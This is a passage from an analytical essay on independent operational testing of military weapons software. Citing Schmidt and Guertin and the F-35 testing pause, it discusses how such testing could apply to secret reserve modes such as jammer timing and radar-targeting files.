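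Independent testing matters because the people who build a weapon, and the commanders who need it, have reasons to hope that it works. Schmidt and Guertin say independent tests have repeatedly exposed serious flaws that others missed. They are clearly attached to their old office, but the F-35 gives their claim some support. In February 2024 the aircraft's operational testers stopped testing its new software because it had serious deficiencies and was unstable. A contractor working to a deadline would have found it harder to stop.

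Secrecy strengthens this argument. If only a few dozen people are cleared to review a reserve mode, losing one independent team could remove most of those who are free to say it does not work.

Schmidt and Guertin also argue that cutting tests can slow a weapon's adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on equipment whose limits they don't know. This is plausible for a new drone, which a commander can choose not to use. It is less reassuring for a reserve mode that switches on across a whole force at once, because a commander who doubts the mode may not be able to opt out.

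For fast-changing software, they favour small updates, automated tests after every change, and trials by front-line units that can revert to the earlier version. They warn that many automated tools for operational testing are still immature, and that a simulator with small errors can give misleadingly good results. Updates also have to work with other systems. After the US Navy delivered one networking capability over the air, checking that it worked with everything else was slow and complicated.

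A force could apply this advice to the code that runs reserve modes, but not directly to the modes themselves, because front-line trials would expose a secret waveform. Units could run each new program with ordinary values for months and report faults, while a small independent team tested the secret values in chambers and simulators. The team could approve a jammer's new timing quickly if the worst result was a wasted transmission, and take longer over a file that decides which radars a munition attacks.
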